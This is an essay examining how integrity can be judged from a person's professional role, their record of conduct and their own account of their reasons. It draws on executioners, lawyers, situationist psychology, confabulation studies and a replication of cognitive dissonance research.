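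Sanson's most interesting argument, about refusing orders, has some force. An examiner who withheld prizes from arrogant candidates would change the meaning of every prize she did award. But Mercier asks only that Sanson not *always* kill when his role requires it, and Sanson could agree to this without becoming a judge of guilt. For example, he could refuse to carry out sentences from any court that did not let the accused speak. When he did execute someone, he would rely on the fairness of the trial and not on his own view of what the person had done. So a person can follow a role's rules in ordinary cases, without reconsidering every act, and still have limits that do not depend on the role. MacIntyre's kind of integrity seems to require no more than this.

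### Lawyers who argue what they do not believe

Thousands of lawyers argue every day for conclusions they think are false, and they have little freedom to hold back. *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View* (Markovits, 2003) cites a court that considered a lawyer's failure to argue a case before the jury. Courts ordinarily treat such a failure as a tactical choice and do not review it, but this court called it incompetence because the lawyer had acted on his conscience.

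Markovits thinks critics make two separate complaints about lawyers. The first is that lawyers unfairly favour their clients. Lawyers usually answer that everyone's rights are safest when each side has an advocate. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer the second complaint, that lawyers deceive juries, exploit unfair advantages and attack honest witnesses. A lawyer who wants to be honest, fair and kind does these things herself. The usual defence gives other people a reason to put up with her conduct, but it doesn't explain how that conduct could belong to a life she would want to lead.

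Markovits explains the difference with the case of Jim, who can save nineteen people by shooting one. He thinks that shooting might be the best thing to do, but that Jim would still lose his integrity by doing it, because avoiding such killings is among his deepest commitments. Markovits then imagines the same offer being made to Jane, who leads the underground resistance to the dictator who has taken the prisoners. She has long aspired to face terrible decisions with courage and self-command. If she shoots, she regrets the death but does not betray her own ideals. After the war, Jane's integrity may be the one at risk. Jim can accept losing an election as part of his commitment to democracy, but Jane would betray her ideals by accepting defeat, because they are about exercising power effectively.

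On this view, a lawyer can keep her integrity if her profession gives her ideals of her own, as the resistance did for Jane. She can then describe her work in terms of those ideals. Markovits borrows one from Keats, who admired the poet's "negative capability", the ability to remain in doubt and speak for things other than himself. A lawyer with this ability lends her voice to people who could not speak well for themselves. She doesn't lie when she presents an argument she rejects, because her task is to show what might be true. Speaking for others in this way also makes her a kind of peacemaker, who keeps people with incompatible interests arguing within one legal system.

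Lawyers who live by this ideal can end up withholding their opinions even from friends. Arthur Hill represented Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921. Twenty years after the case, he still would not tell a friend whether he thought they were guilty, because he had been their counsel. An admirer might call this lifelong loyalty, but it also kept his friend from learning what he thought about one of the most important events of his career.

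Markovits agrees with Applbaum that professional descriptions can't justify lawyers' conduct to other people. He mentions James Giffard, an eighteenth-century lawyer who tried to have an innocent man hanged so that a client could keep the man's estate. Asked about it later, Giffard distinguished "carrying on a prosecution" from "compassing the death of another man", but no professional ideal could excuse what he did. Markovits thinks that a lawyer can still preserve her integrity by redescribing her work if other arguments have already justified her role. For this purpose, the description has to convince only her.

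But she has to believe it in good faith, and people can't simply decide to believe things. Although most non-lawyers reject it, Markovits thinks a lawyer will go on believing it only if her profession is "insular", meaning that its members don't look to outsiders for their ideals. He suspects that lawyers were insular until well into the nineteenth century, while they still trained their own apprentices and governed themselves. Modern lawyers study at universities, and public rules govern their conduct. He concludes that they can only imitate the old ideals, and that "the price of mere mimicry is the lawyer's integrity."

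### Whether insulation protects integrity or destroys it

Markovits thinks a lawyer can keep her integrity only if criticism from outside her profession does not shake her. MacIntyre comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that people insulated in this way have lost the ability to question their roles and so can't have integrity.

They disagree partly because Markovits wants people to be able to regard their acts as their own, while MacIntyre wants them to bring one character to every role. J regarded his acts as his own duty, and he was very well insulated. Markovits still could not approve of him, because Markovits first requires an independent justification of the role. But somebody has to recheck that justification as circumstances change, and a fully insulated person would be the least likely to notice that it no longer held.

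MacIntyre therefore seems to be right about insulation, which helps modern lawyers. Suppose a lawyer's sister asks her how she can defend people she thinks are guilty. The lawyer listens, admits that some of what she does is ugly, and still believes in good faith that everyone accused of a crime should have someone on their side. Her belief is better founded than that of a lawyer who has never heard the objection. Markovits offers no evidence that modern lawyers cannot hold such beliefs, and he says he is in no position to judge how widely they feel the crisis he describes.

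He may also exaggerate how much lawyers have to deceive. On Moran's definition, a lawyer's sincerity depends on how she presents herself. In a closing speech she presents herself as an advocate, and a jury that understands this will not take the speech as a statement of her beliefs. Cross-examination is harder to defend. If she confuses a truthful witness to make the jury think the witness unreliable, she is trying to give them a false belief, and their knowing that she is an advocate does not excuse it.

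### What J, Sanson and the lawyer could each say

J, Sanson and the lawyer would all fail a test that required the same acts in every role, but all three could sincerely pass one that required only the same principles. The problem with the second test is that "do whatever your role requires" is itself a single principle, which anyone can apply in every role. J lived by it, and it made him perfectly consistent while giving him no reason to refuse anything.

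So we also need to know whether people would question their roles. Covaleskie asks trainee teachers what they would happily be fired for or resign over, and thinks those with no answer have no integrity as teachers. J would have had no answer about his work on the railways. Applbaum's Sanson has one, since he would resign if his work no longer served public order. A lawyer might say she would never help a client commit perjury. But people can sincerely name a limit and later ignore it, so we have to look at what they did.

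We could ask whether J always kept to his role. Suppose he had once looked up what a train was carrying because he was expecting a parcel, or held a train for a friend who was late. His habit of not knowing would then look selective, and the real reason for it would be something other than his role, such as fear of what he might find. If he had never made an exception, he probably did act out of duty. His defence would still fail, because it would only show how completely he had given up asking whether his duties were the right ones.

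Sanson's case is harder because little of his own testimony survives. In 1789, he wrote to the National Assembly on behalf of all executioners while it was debating whether they could be full citizens. He argued that either crime must go unpunished or someone must punish it. He later told the authorities that he could not carry out every execution with a sword. He was evidently willing to raise objections, but these two concerned the standing of executioners and the method of killing, and do not show whether he ever objected to a sentence.

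Sanson's grandson published what he said were extracts from Sanson's diaries, including the line "great citizens and good men follow one another continuously to the guillotine." If the line is genuine, Sanson believed the Terror was killing good people and carried on regardless, which would count heavily against his claim to be serving public order. But The Paris Review points out that no such diaries have survived, and that the extracts conveniently match the grandson's own shame about the family trade. Markovits thinks Sanson lost himself completely in his role, while Applbaum thinks he was too notorious to disappear into it. To choose between these readings, we would want to know whether he ever tried to refuse an execution and whether he had any other way to earn a living. He resigned about a year after the Terror ended, but apparently from exhaustion, so his resignation does not show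 that he had reached a moral limit.

We can learn much more about a living lawyer. Markovits says that even by the profession's own ideals, a lawyer may not destroy evidence, run up costs to keep a case out of court, or discredit a witness by appealing to a jury's racial prejudices. If she keeps to these limits when breaking them would win the case and nobody would find out, she probably does hold those ideals. If she also misleads her husband about money, her role as an advocate can't explain that.

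It would also help to see how the lawyer reacts when an opponent attacks a truthful witness of hers. She says such attacks are a legitimate part of a fair system, but she may be upset by this one and still accept that her opponent was entitled to make it. If she calls it a disgrace and does the same thing herself the following week, her principle was only an excuse for winning.

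## The view that the record of conduct decides

On this view, a person's record settles doubts about their integrity, and their account of themselves adds nothing. Someone who holds it might suggest that we ignore the lawyer's defense of her methods and look at how she treated her last fifty witnesses.

### The case for ignoring the account

The best argument for the view builds on Taylor's point that being committed to something includes acting on it. Commitments are for guiding action. If patients would hear exactly the same things whether or not the hospital manager was committed to honesty, it is hard to see what that commitment consists of.

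The philosopher John Doris takes a similar approach to character in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. He thinks that calling people loyal partly means expecting them to act loyally much more often than chance when loyalty is called for. He considers someone whose crippling shyness always prevents them from acting on their friendliness. Such a person may be friendly underneath, but anyone who says so after repeated unfriendly behaviour has the burden of proof. A manager who says she is honest at heart but has always been too frightened to show it has the same burden.

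A record is also harder to fake than a statement. The manager can say in a few seconds that honesty comes first, but giving patients bad news for ten years would involve hundreds of painful conversations. A hypocrite who got through them all would have done nearly everything an honest manager does.

Finally, other people have to live with what she does. Doris quotes Nick Carraway, the narrator of *The Great Gatsby*, who says of conduct that "after a certain point I don't care what it's founded on." A patient waiting for a test result could reasonably feel the same.

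### Behavioral integrity

Management researchers have studied how much it matters to employees that managers' deeds match their words. In *Behavioral Integrity*, Simons (2002) uses the title term for the match people perceive between the two, especially in keeping promises and acting on professed values. The values needn't be good ones, so a manager who threatens to dismiss the slowest worker every month, and does it, has high behavioral integrity.

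Employees seem to care a great deal about whether leaders' words match their deeds. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (2015) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that behavioral integrity had stronger effects on trust and job performance than "moral integrity", a related measure that includes the leader's ethics. Simons also surveyed more than 6,500 employees at 76 Holiday Inn hotels and found that hotels were more profitable where staff thought managers kept their word. The survey doesn't show which caused which, since managers at a profitable hotel probably find it easier to keep their promises.

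Behavioral integrity is a perception, so employees can be wrong about it. To judge it, they also need to know what the manager said, because a manager who stays silent breaks a promise only if she promised to speak. This research therefore supports checking people's words against their conduct rather than ignoring their words.

The timing of the manager's statements also matters. Bauman (2011), in *Integrity, Identity, and Why Moral Exemplars Do What Is Right*, discusses David Luban's worry that people who want their beliefs to match their conduct tend to change their principles to excuse what they have done. Bauman thinks people rarely do this out of a desire for real moral integrity, and more often because they want success or money. Whatever her motive, the manager could make her words match her deeds by announcing lower standards afterward, so her staff should compare her conduct with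 what she said beforehand.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

A record of conduct can settle doubts about integrity only if people behave consistently enough for it to reveal something about them. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this by giving nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed that nobody could find out.

In one kind of test, the researchers collected children's answers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with an answer key. The children then marked their own work, and any changed answers showed who had cheated. In another test, children had to make marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score meant they had almost certainly looked. The researchers also let children report their own results in athletic contests, and gave them puzzle boxes containing coins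 to see who would keep them.

Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between single tests was about 0.23. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, that correlation would mean that about 62% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with about 38% of those who had been honest on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is "a function of the situation," not an "inner entity."

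Children were much more consistent when the situation hardly changed. Copying from an answer key on a general information test correlated 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test about six months later. A teacher could therefore have predicted quite well who would copy again, but would have had little idea who would take the coins.

### The situationist argument

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used findings like these to argue that most people don't have the traits we usually credit them with, a position called situationism. On this view, people can still behave consistently over time in very similar situations, and Doris calls the dispositions behind such behaviour "local" traits. But he thinks most people lack the kind of honesty or compassion that appears reliably across very different situations.

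*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. The psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin had planted a dime in the coin return for some of the callers. Of the 16 who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with only one of the 25 who didn't. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. When they were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did when sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

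Researchers have had trouble replicating the dime study, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), though many other studies found that mood affects helping. Laboratory emergencies may also be misleading. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about 91% of them. On average, though, fewer than four of about sixteen bystanders intervened.

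These experiments also observed each person only once. They show that circumstances strongly affect how many people help, but they cannot show whether the same people tend to be the more helpful ones each time. Even if a dime makes everyone more helpful, a kind person may still help more often than a selfish one, with or without the dime. Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly, so their results are better evidence about consistency.

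Even repeated tests may not measure what the researchers intend. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), accepts the data but argues that the experiments are inadequate tests of character, partly because they ignore how the person sees the situation. A boy who pockets loose coins may believe that people are entitled to keep what they find. If so, he has not acted against his own principles, although the researchers count him as dishonest.

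Bauman also accepts the findings, but thinks they are compatible with integrity. He draws on research suggesting that moral commitments affect behaviour more when they come readily to mind, and argues that people whose commitments are central to their identity can therefore be steadier across situations. That may explain why some people resist pressures that most people give in to, but we still need to look at what people do to identify the ones who resist.

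### Averaging many acts

Situationists in psychology often argued that behaviour in one situation seldom correlates above 0.30, or at most 0.40, with behaviour in another, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains. In 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that they expected too much from single acts. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but when he averaged many days, he found clear and stable differences between the students.

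Teachers rely on the same principle when they set an exam with many questions. A good student may misread one question and a weak student may guess another correctly, but over fifty questions luck tends to cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. If *r* is the average correlation between single tests and *k* is the number of tests, then:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

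Reliability here means the expected correlation between people's averages on these tests and their averages on another set of the same size and kind. For ten tests with an average correlation of 0.23 between them, the reliability is 2.3 divided by 3.07, or about 0.75. It would be about 0.37 for two tests, 0.60 for five and 0.86 for twenty.

To see why the formula works, suppose that 23% of the variation in each test comes from something all the tests share, such as a general tendency to be honest, and the other 77% is specific to that test. Averaging ten tests leaves the shared part at 23 but cuts the specific part to a tenth, or 7.7. The shared part is then 23 out of 30.7, or about 75% of the variation in the average.

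If the hospital manager's staff know of only one or two times she kept quiet, they have learned little about how honest she generally is. She may have been ill or badly advised, and an honest person might have done the same. But if she kept quiet on eight of ten quite different occasions when a patient needed to know something, bad luck is a poor explanation. Likewise, one or two admirable disclosures are only weak evidence that she is honest.

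The first complication is that ten acts predict an average much better than they predict the next act. With the same figures, a person's average over ten tests would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with their result on one new test. Her staff might know quite well what kind of manager she is and still be unable to predict whether she will tell the truth on a given occasion.

The choice of acts to average also matters. In a study published in 1982, Walter Mischel and Philip Peake measured college students' conscientiousness by such things as punctuality and the neatness of their notes. Averaging each measure over repeated occasions made it steadier, but the average correlation between different measures was still only about 0.13. We can learn a lot about a student's punctuality from a hundred mornings, but very little about the rest of their conscientiousness. To judge someone's honesty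 in general, we need to observe them on many different kinds of occasion, not just many times.

The formula also assumes that the acts don't influence one another, but dishonest acts often do. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) describes six experiments in which repeated transgressions could lead people into continuous cheating. If the manager hides one mistake and then tells nine lies to keep it hidden, we learn less about her general honesty than if she had told ten unrelated lies, though her patients may suffer just as much.

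Finally, an average gives every act equal weight, though some acts deserve more. Doris points out that we learn most about a person from behaviour that the situation doesn't make easy. We learn almost nothing about a manager when she passes on good news, because nearly any manager would, but we learn a good deal when she admits a mistake that could get her fired. Doris also notes that we expect more consistency of some traits than of others. A compassionate person can pass by some people in need, but a friend who betrays us once a year is not loyal. This helps explain Solomon's remark that one action may reveal a lack of integrity, which is plausible for a serious betrayal but not for an awkward silence.

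### Newer studies of honesty

Recent experiments fit Epstein's picture fairly well. In a 2016 study by Jan Potters and Jan Stoop, participants played a "mind game" in which they could earn more by lying about something only they knew. The researchers later overpaid some of them by €5 in a bank transfer to see who would report it. Participants who did better in the game were more likely to keep quiet about the extra money, with a correlation of 0.31. The true link between lying in the game and keeping quiet may be stronger, because some who did well were honest and lucky.

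Alain Cohn and Michel Maréchal (2018) had school pupils report the results of coin tosses for money. Those who appeared to cheat were also more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school, behaviour with little obvious connection to a coin toss. However, a pupil who skips homework may be dishonest or may just not care about rules, so the study is better evidence of a general tendency to break rules than of a trait of dishonesty.

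### If-then patterns

Averaging also loses information. Suppose one manager gives patients confirmed results and withholds provisional ones, while another tosses a coin to decide whether to disclose each result. They may disclose equally often, but only the first follows a pattern that patients can rely on.

Mischel, whose 1968 book had started the dispute over traits in psychology, later studied such patterns with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright. At a summer camp for children with behavioural problems, they recorded how each child reacted to situations such as teasing from another child or a warning from an adult. One child might become aggressive when other children teased him but obey adults, while another did the reverse. Many of these differences persisted through the summer. The researchers described them as "if-then" patterns, such as "if a peer teases him, then he shouts."

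Two children can therefore be equally aggressive on average and still have quite different personalities. Behaviour that looks erratic to someone who sees only part of it can prove consistent once we know what the child is responding to. Mischel and Shoda expected a person's behaviour to change when the situation changes, even if the personality stays the same.

This supports the manager who says that her silence followed a rule. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar makes a similar argument about virtue: someone who seems very inconsistent to outsiders may be acting quite consistently given their own values and goals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stable patterns of behavior don't prove that people have virtues. For example, a child may shout whenever a peer teases him, which is consistent but not virtuous.

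### Personality in different roles

In *Trait Self and True Self*, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues (1997) asked college students to rate their traits separately as a student, an employee, a friend, a son or daughter, and a romantic partner. The students tended to describe themselves as most extraverted with friends, most conscientious at work and most neurotic as students. Those whose ratings varied more from role to role tended to report lower well-being. They generally felt less authentic in the roles where they rated themselves as more neurotic and less agreeable.

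Such changes are ordinary, and since they concern personality more than moral standards, they are weak evidence of compartmentalization. Sheldon's students also reported on themselves, and nobody checked how they behaved in each role. A record of their conduct would be much more useful.

### Reading a record

Even a long record can mislead. Doris warns that we usually see other people, including those closest to us, on a limited number of occasions and in few kinds of settings. Their conduct may look steady only because their circumstances are steady. The manager may have been truthful for ten years in a hospital where colleagues checked her work and nobody punished mistakes. If she moves to a hospital where mistakes are punished, her old record may be a poor guide to whether she will stay truthful. Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, similarly holds that people tend to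 misjudge character because they ignore such circumstances.

Judging consistency from a record also requires deciding which acts count as the same kind. An auditor who lists every occasion on which the manager kept information from a patient will find her inconsistent, since she tells some patients and not others. He may find her consistent if he sorts the same occasions by whether the laboratory had confirmed the result, but he might never think to do that unless she told him her rule. A defender of the record could reply that the auditor needs her account only as a suggestion, which he can then check against the list. That is a good reply, but it still gives the account some use.

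A stable if-then pattern, like a single act, may fit more than one motive. The manager might always disclose confirmed results because patients can rely on them, or because the hospital audits them. Observing more disclosures of the same kind would not show which motive is present, because an observer can tell principle from self-interest only in situations where the two lead to different acts.

The conduct that observers see often reveals little about motive. When the manager's superiors are in the room, a truthful answer protects her reputation as well as the patient, so we learn little from it about why she gave it. Hartshorne and May's tests were informative because the children thought nobody could catch them, and Potters and Stoop's bank transfer didn't look like a test. A manager's staff usually can't arrange such tests, and most of what they know about her comes from meetings where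 she knows they are listening.

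## Whether sincere people know why they acted

The hospital manager's staff could list every time she kept quiet and still not know whether she was following a rule or avoiding unpleasant conversations. It seems natural to ask her, since she made the decisions. J, the railwayman, has a similar claim to be heard when he says that duty kept him from asking about his trains, since nobody else had access to his thoughts when he stopped being curious.

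Psychologists have tested how much people know about their own reasons by secretly influencing their choices. They often find that people confabulate, which means they give a false explanation of why they acted and believe it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known of these studies. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by picked the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered.

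In another study, 81 male students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". On average, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

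According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice usually ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than recalling how they made it. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may only have thought about why people generally enjoy parties and then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this theory by asking women to read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect a reader.

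The readers were very good at saying what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. The outsiders did about as well as the readers on every rating and made much the same mistakes.

So people can be right about their reasons without having special access to them. If the manager says she kept quiet because provisional results mislead patients, she may well be correct. But a deputy who knew the hospital's rules could have suggested the same explanation, and if she reached it the same way he did, her sincerity adds little evidence that it is true.

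Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own history and what they were attending to, and that they know what they felt and planned better than any observer does. The manager can probably tell us whether she was thinking about the provisional scan and whether she intended to telephone the patient on Friday. But she is a less reliable witness to whether the thought about the scan kept her quiet.

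The same distinction applies to J, who is answering years later. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what influenced them and instead cite what usually influences people. J's answer, "It was not for someone in my position to know", is what his society had taught him to say.

### Defending the opposite view

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to separate people's choices from their explanations. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment, in which participants chose which of two women's faces was more attractive, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and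 some justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

Moral opinions matter far more to a person's integrity than a preference between two strangers' faces does. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to complete a survey on a clipboard. About half of them rated general moral principles from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), and the others rated current issues such as government surveillance of e-mail. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three of the answers.

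When participants turned back to the first page, two of the three statements had the opposite meaning. A slip of paper carrying the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed wording underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of what participants then said, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their original position at least once.

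This doesn't show that the participants had no moral views. Most people see some value in both privacy and security, and someone who defends surveillance after the switch may be giving reasons that matter to them. The participants also saw what looked like their own answer and had no reason to suspect a trick. In Moran's terms, they may have made up their minds again by thinking about surveillance, as his farmer does by looking at the sky.

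But they were explaining marks they had not made, so their explanations were false. The experiment therefore counts against treating a fluent and sincere defence of a principle as proof that the speaker already held it. A false explanation may also have lasting effects. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have found choice blindness in various domains, and that people's liking for the option they rejected can increase after a swap.

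### Tossing a coin in private

The participants in these experiments had little to gain from giving a particular explanation. People whose integrity is in doubt usually have much to gain, and the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues began a series of experiments on such cases in the 1990s.

The experimenters asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another person. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters supplied a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest way to decide. Participants decided alone, and many said they had tossed the coin.

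A fair coin would have given about half of these people the better task, but the great majority got it, much as if they had chosen it for themselves. Yet they rated their way of deciding as more moral than people who had not used the coin rated theirs. Some may have decided only after the toss that heads meant they had won, or tossed again when they lost.

The results show that some participants favoured themselves, but not which ones, since many would have won a fair toss. It is also unclear how sincere the cheats were. The bias remained when the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin to make the outcome unambiguous, so some people must have known they had lost, which makes them look more like hypocrites than confabulators. But the bias disappeared when participants decided in front of a mirror, which suggests that it depended partly on their not paying attention to their own standards.

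The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the stocking study that sincere people misreport their reasons. But they show that using a fair procedure, or saying that one used it, is poor evidence that fairness determined the decision. If the manager says she always consults a colleague before withholding a result, we should also ask whether she has ever consulted one and then done something she was dreading.

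### Luban's argument

In *Integrity: Its Causes and Cures* (2003), the legal ethicist David Luban argues that the wish for integrity can corrupt a person's principles. He thinks everyone is driven to bring their conduct and principles into harmony, because a clash between them produces the discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

People can remove the discomfort in two ways. The "high road" is to change their conduct to fit their principles. Luban's example is a lawyer who resigns when a client's demands would require cheating, shredding documents and covering things up, as some of the lawyers for the energy company Enron might have done. People who do this can lose their jobs, and their colleagues may tell them that they are objecting to normal business. The other way, changing their principles to fit their conduct, is much easier.

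Suppose a young lawyer believes that she must never help a client hide evidence. A partner asks her to delay handing over some damaging files, and she does, but feels bad about it. After a few months, she thinks delay is only a tactic and the real wrong would be destroying files. After a few years, she thinks a lawyer's duty is to hand over only what the other side has the skill to ask for. Her conduct now matches her principles, and she can explain both without hesitation.

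A lawyer who had always held this view and lived by it would give the same account just as sincerely. We can't tell the two lawyers apart by asking whether their accounts are sincere or fit what they do now. If Luban is right that people often change their principles in this way, a self-account that fits the person's conduct proves very little about their integrity.

Bauman replies that ambition is more often to blame than a desire for integrity, but this doesn't make the lawyer's account any better as evidence. If she changed her principles because she wanted to become a partner, her new principles would fit her conduct just as well.

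### The experiments behind Luban's argument

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Two years later, he and James Carlsmith published an experiment in which students did a very boring task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. Students paid $1 for saying so later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but that students paid $1 had no such excuse and reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

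In later induced-compliance experiments, researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse rather than their payment. For example, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper (1983) recruited 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus. One group wrote essays in favour of the ban after a reminder that they could refuse, a second was told to write such essays, and a third wrote against the ban. The first group's attitudes moved furthest towards the ban. Dissonance theorists think students who felt free to refuse could not blame the experimenter for what they had written, so they changed their opinions to justify it.

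Two older studies that Nisbett and Wilson describe suggest that people often don't notice such changes, which would strengthen Luban's argument. In one, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked students who had written against their own views what they had thought a week earlier. The students' opinions had shifted substantially, but they said they had always held the new ones.

George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing, the policy of taking children to schools in other districts to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed it in small groups with a student secretly working for the researchers, who had prepared arguments against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. On average, they also remembered having opposed it before the discussion, although the researchers had warned that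 they would check the students' memories against their original answers.

If Luban's lawyer is like these students, she will sincerely say that she has never changed her mind. To find out whether she has, we would need something she wrote or said before the partner asked her to delay the files.

### The 2024 replication

The induced-compliance experiment now looks much less secure. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated it with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). In nearly all the laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees. Some students wrote in favour of an increase after a reminder that they could refuse, and others did so on instruction. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

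After exclusions, the main comparison included about 3,800 students, who rated their support for higher fees from 1 to 9. Support averaged 2.60 among those who had felt freer to refuse and 2.66 among those following instructions. Freedom of choice made no detectable difference, although dissonance researchers had long considered it essential.

Writing the essay did make a small difference. The students who suggested other policies gave an average rating of only 2.14. In the laboratories that also measured opinions beforehand, support rose by about one point in both groups that wrote for higher fees and by about half a point in the third group. The essay therefore seems to have shifted opinion by about half a point, and most students still firmly opposed the increase.

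Why it did so is unclear. Students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had been free to refuse, the most conflicted ended up less favourable to the increase than the rest. Perhaps they had opposed it most strongly to begin with. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which would not require discomfort.

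Defenders of the theory objected that students in the instructed group had still felt somewhat free to refuse. These students rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 in the group that received the reminder, so perhaps both groups felt responsible enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that they had found nine earlier studies in which the instructed group felt even freer and the researchers still counted the results as support for the theory.

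Sleegers and colleagues agree that their result doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance, because researchers have tested the theory in other ways. But they reviewed 104 earlier studies of this kind, and half had 13.5 or fewer participants per group. In none of them had the researchers preregistered their methods, or publicly committed to them before collecting data. Croyle and Cooper had only ten students in each group. The large replication deserves much more weight than a collection of studies like these.

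This weakens Luban's argument, which depends on people revising their principles because they feel responsible for conduct that violates them. The best experiment of this kind found no sign that feeling freer to refuse made any difference. The remaining effect is that arguing for a view makes people slightly more favourable to it, whether or not they chose to argue for it. That could still affect a lawyer who writes justifications for delay every day, though nobody can calculate the effect of ten years of this from the effect of a five-minute essay.

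Luban is still right that a sincere and harmonious account could result from changed principles. But we have no good evidence that such accounts usually arise this way, so calling them "worthless" is too strong.

### Criticism of Nisbett and Wilson

The claim that people misreport their reasons doesn't depend on dissonance theory, but it has its own critics. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own results could come from demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that lead participants to say what they think the researcher wants. For example, an interviewer asked the shoppers to pick the best stockings and explain their choice, and some may have mentioned the weave out of politeness when they had no idea why they chose that pair.

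Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that the causes people overlooked may have been only partly responsible for what they did. A student who says he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right, even if the word "ocean" also made him more likely to think of it.

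In the study of the job applicant, Nisbett and Bellows compared the readers' average reports with the average effects of five details, so their correlations don't show how well each reader understood her own judgment. Other psychologists later reanalysed the study and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons.

These criticisms make it hard to accept Nisbett and Wilson's most pessimistic statements, but they don't explain away the central finding. The stockings were identical, so any shopper who sincerely said one pair was better made was wrong. We can conclude that people sometimes give false reasons in good faith, but not that they usually do.

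### Asking more carefully

Perhaps people would explain their actions better if someone questioned them properly. Some evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher said "good" or "uh-huh" whenever a participant used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun. Participants began to use more of these words, and early researchers reported that the participants didn't know why. Later researchers questioned participants at greater length and found that everyone who had begun to use more of the words knew that these words prompted the researcher's response.

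Nisbett and Wilson reply that the questions may have suggested the connection, and that it was unusually easy to spot. A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier supports their caution. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord moving. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me."

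After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned Maier's hint. But the questioning may have led them to whichever explanation sounded most plausible. When Maier showed some people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord, all of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

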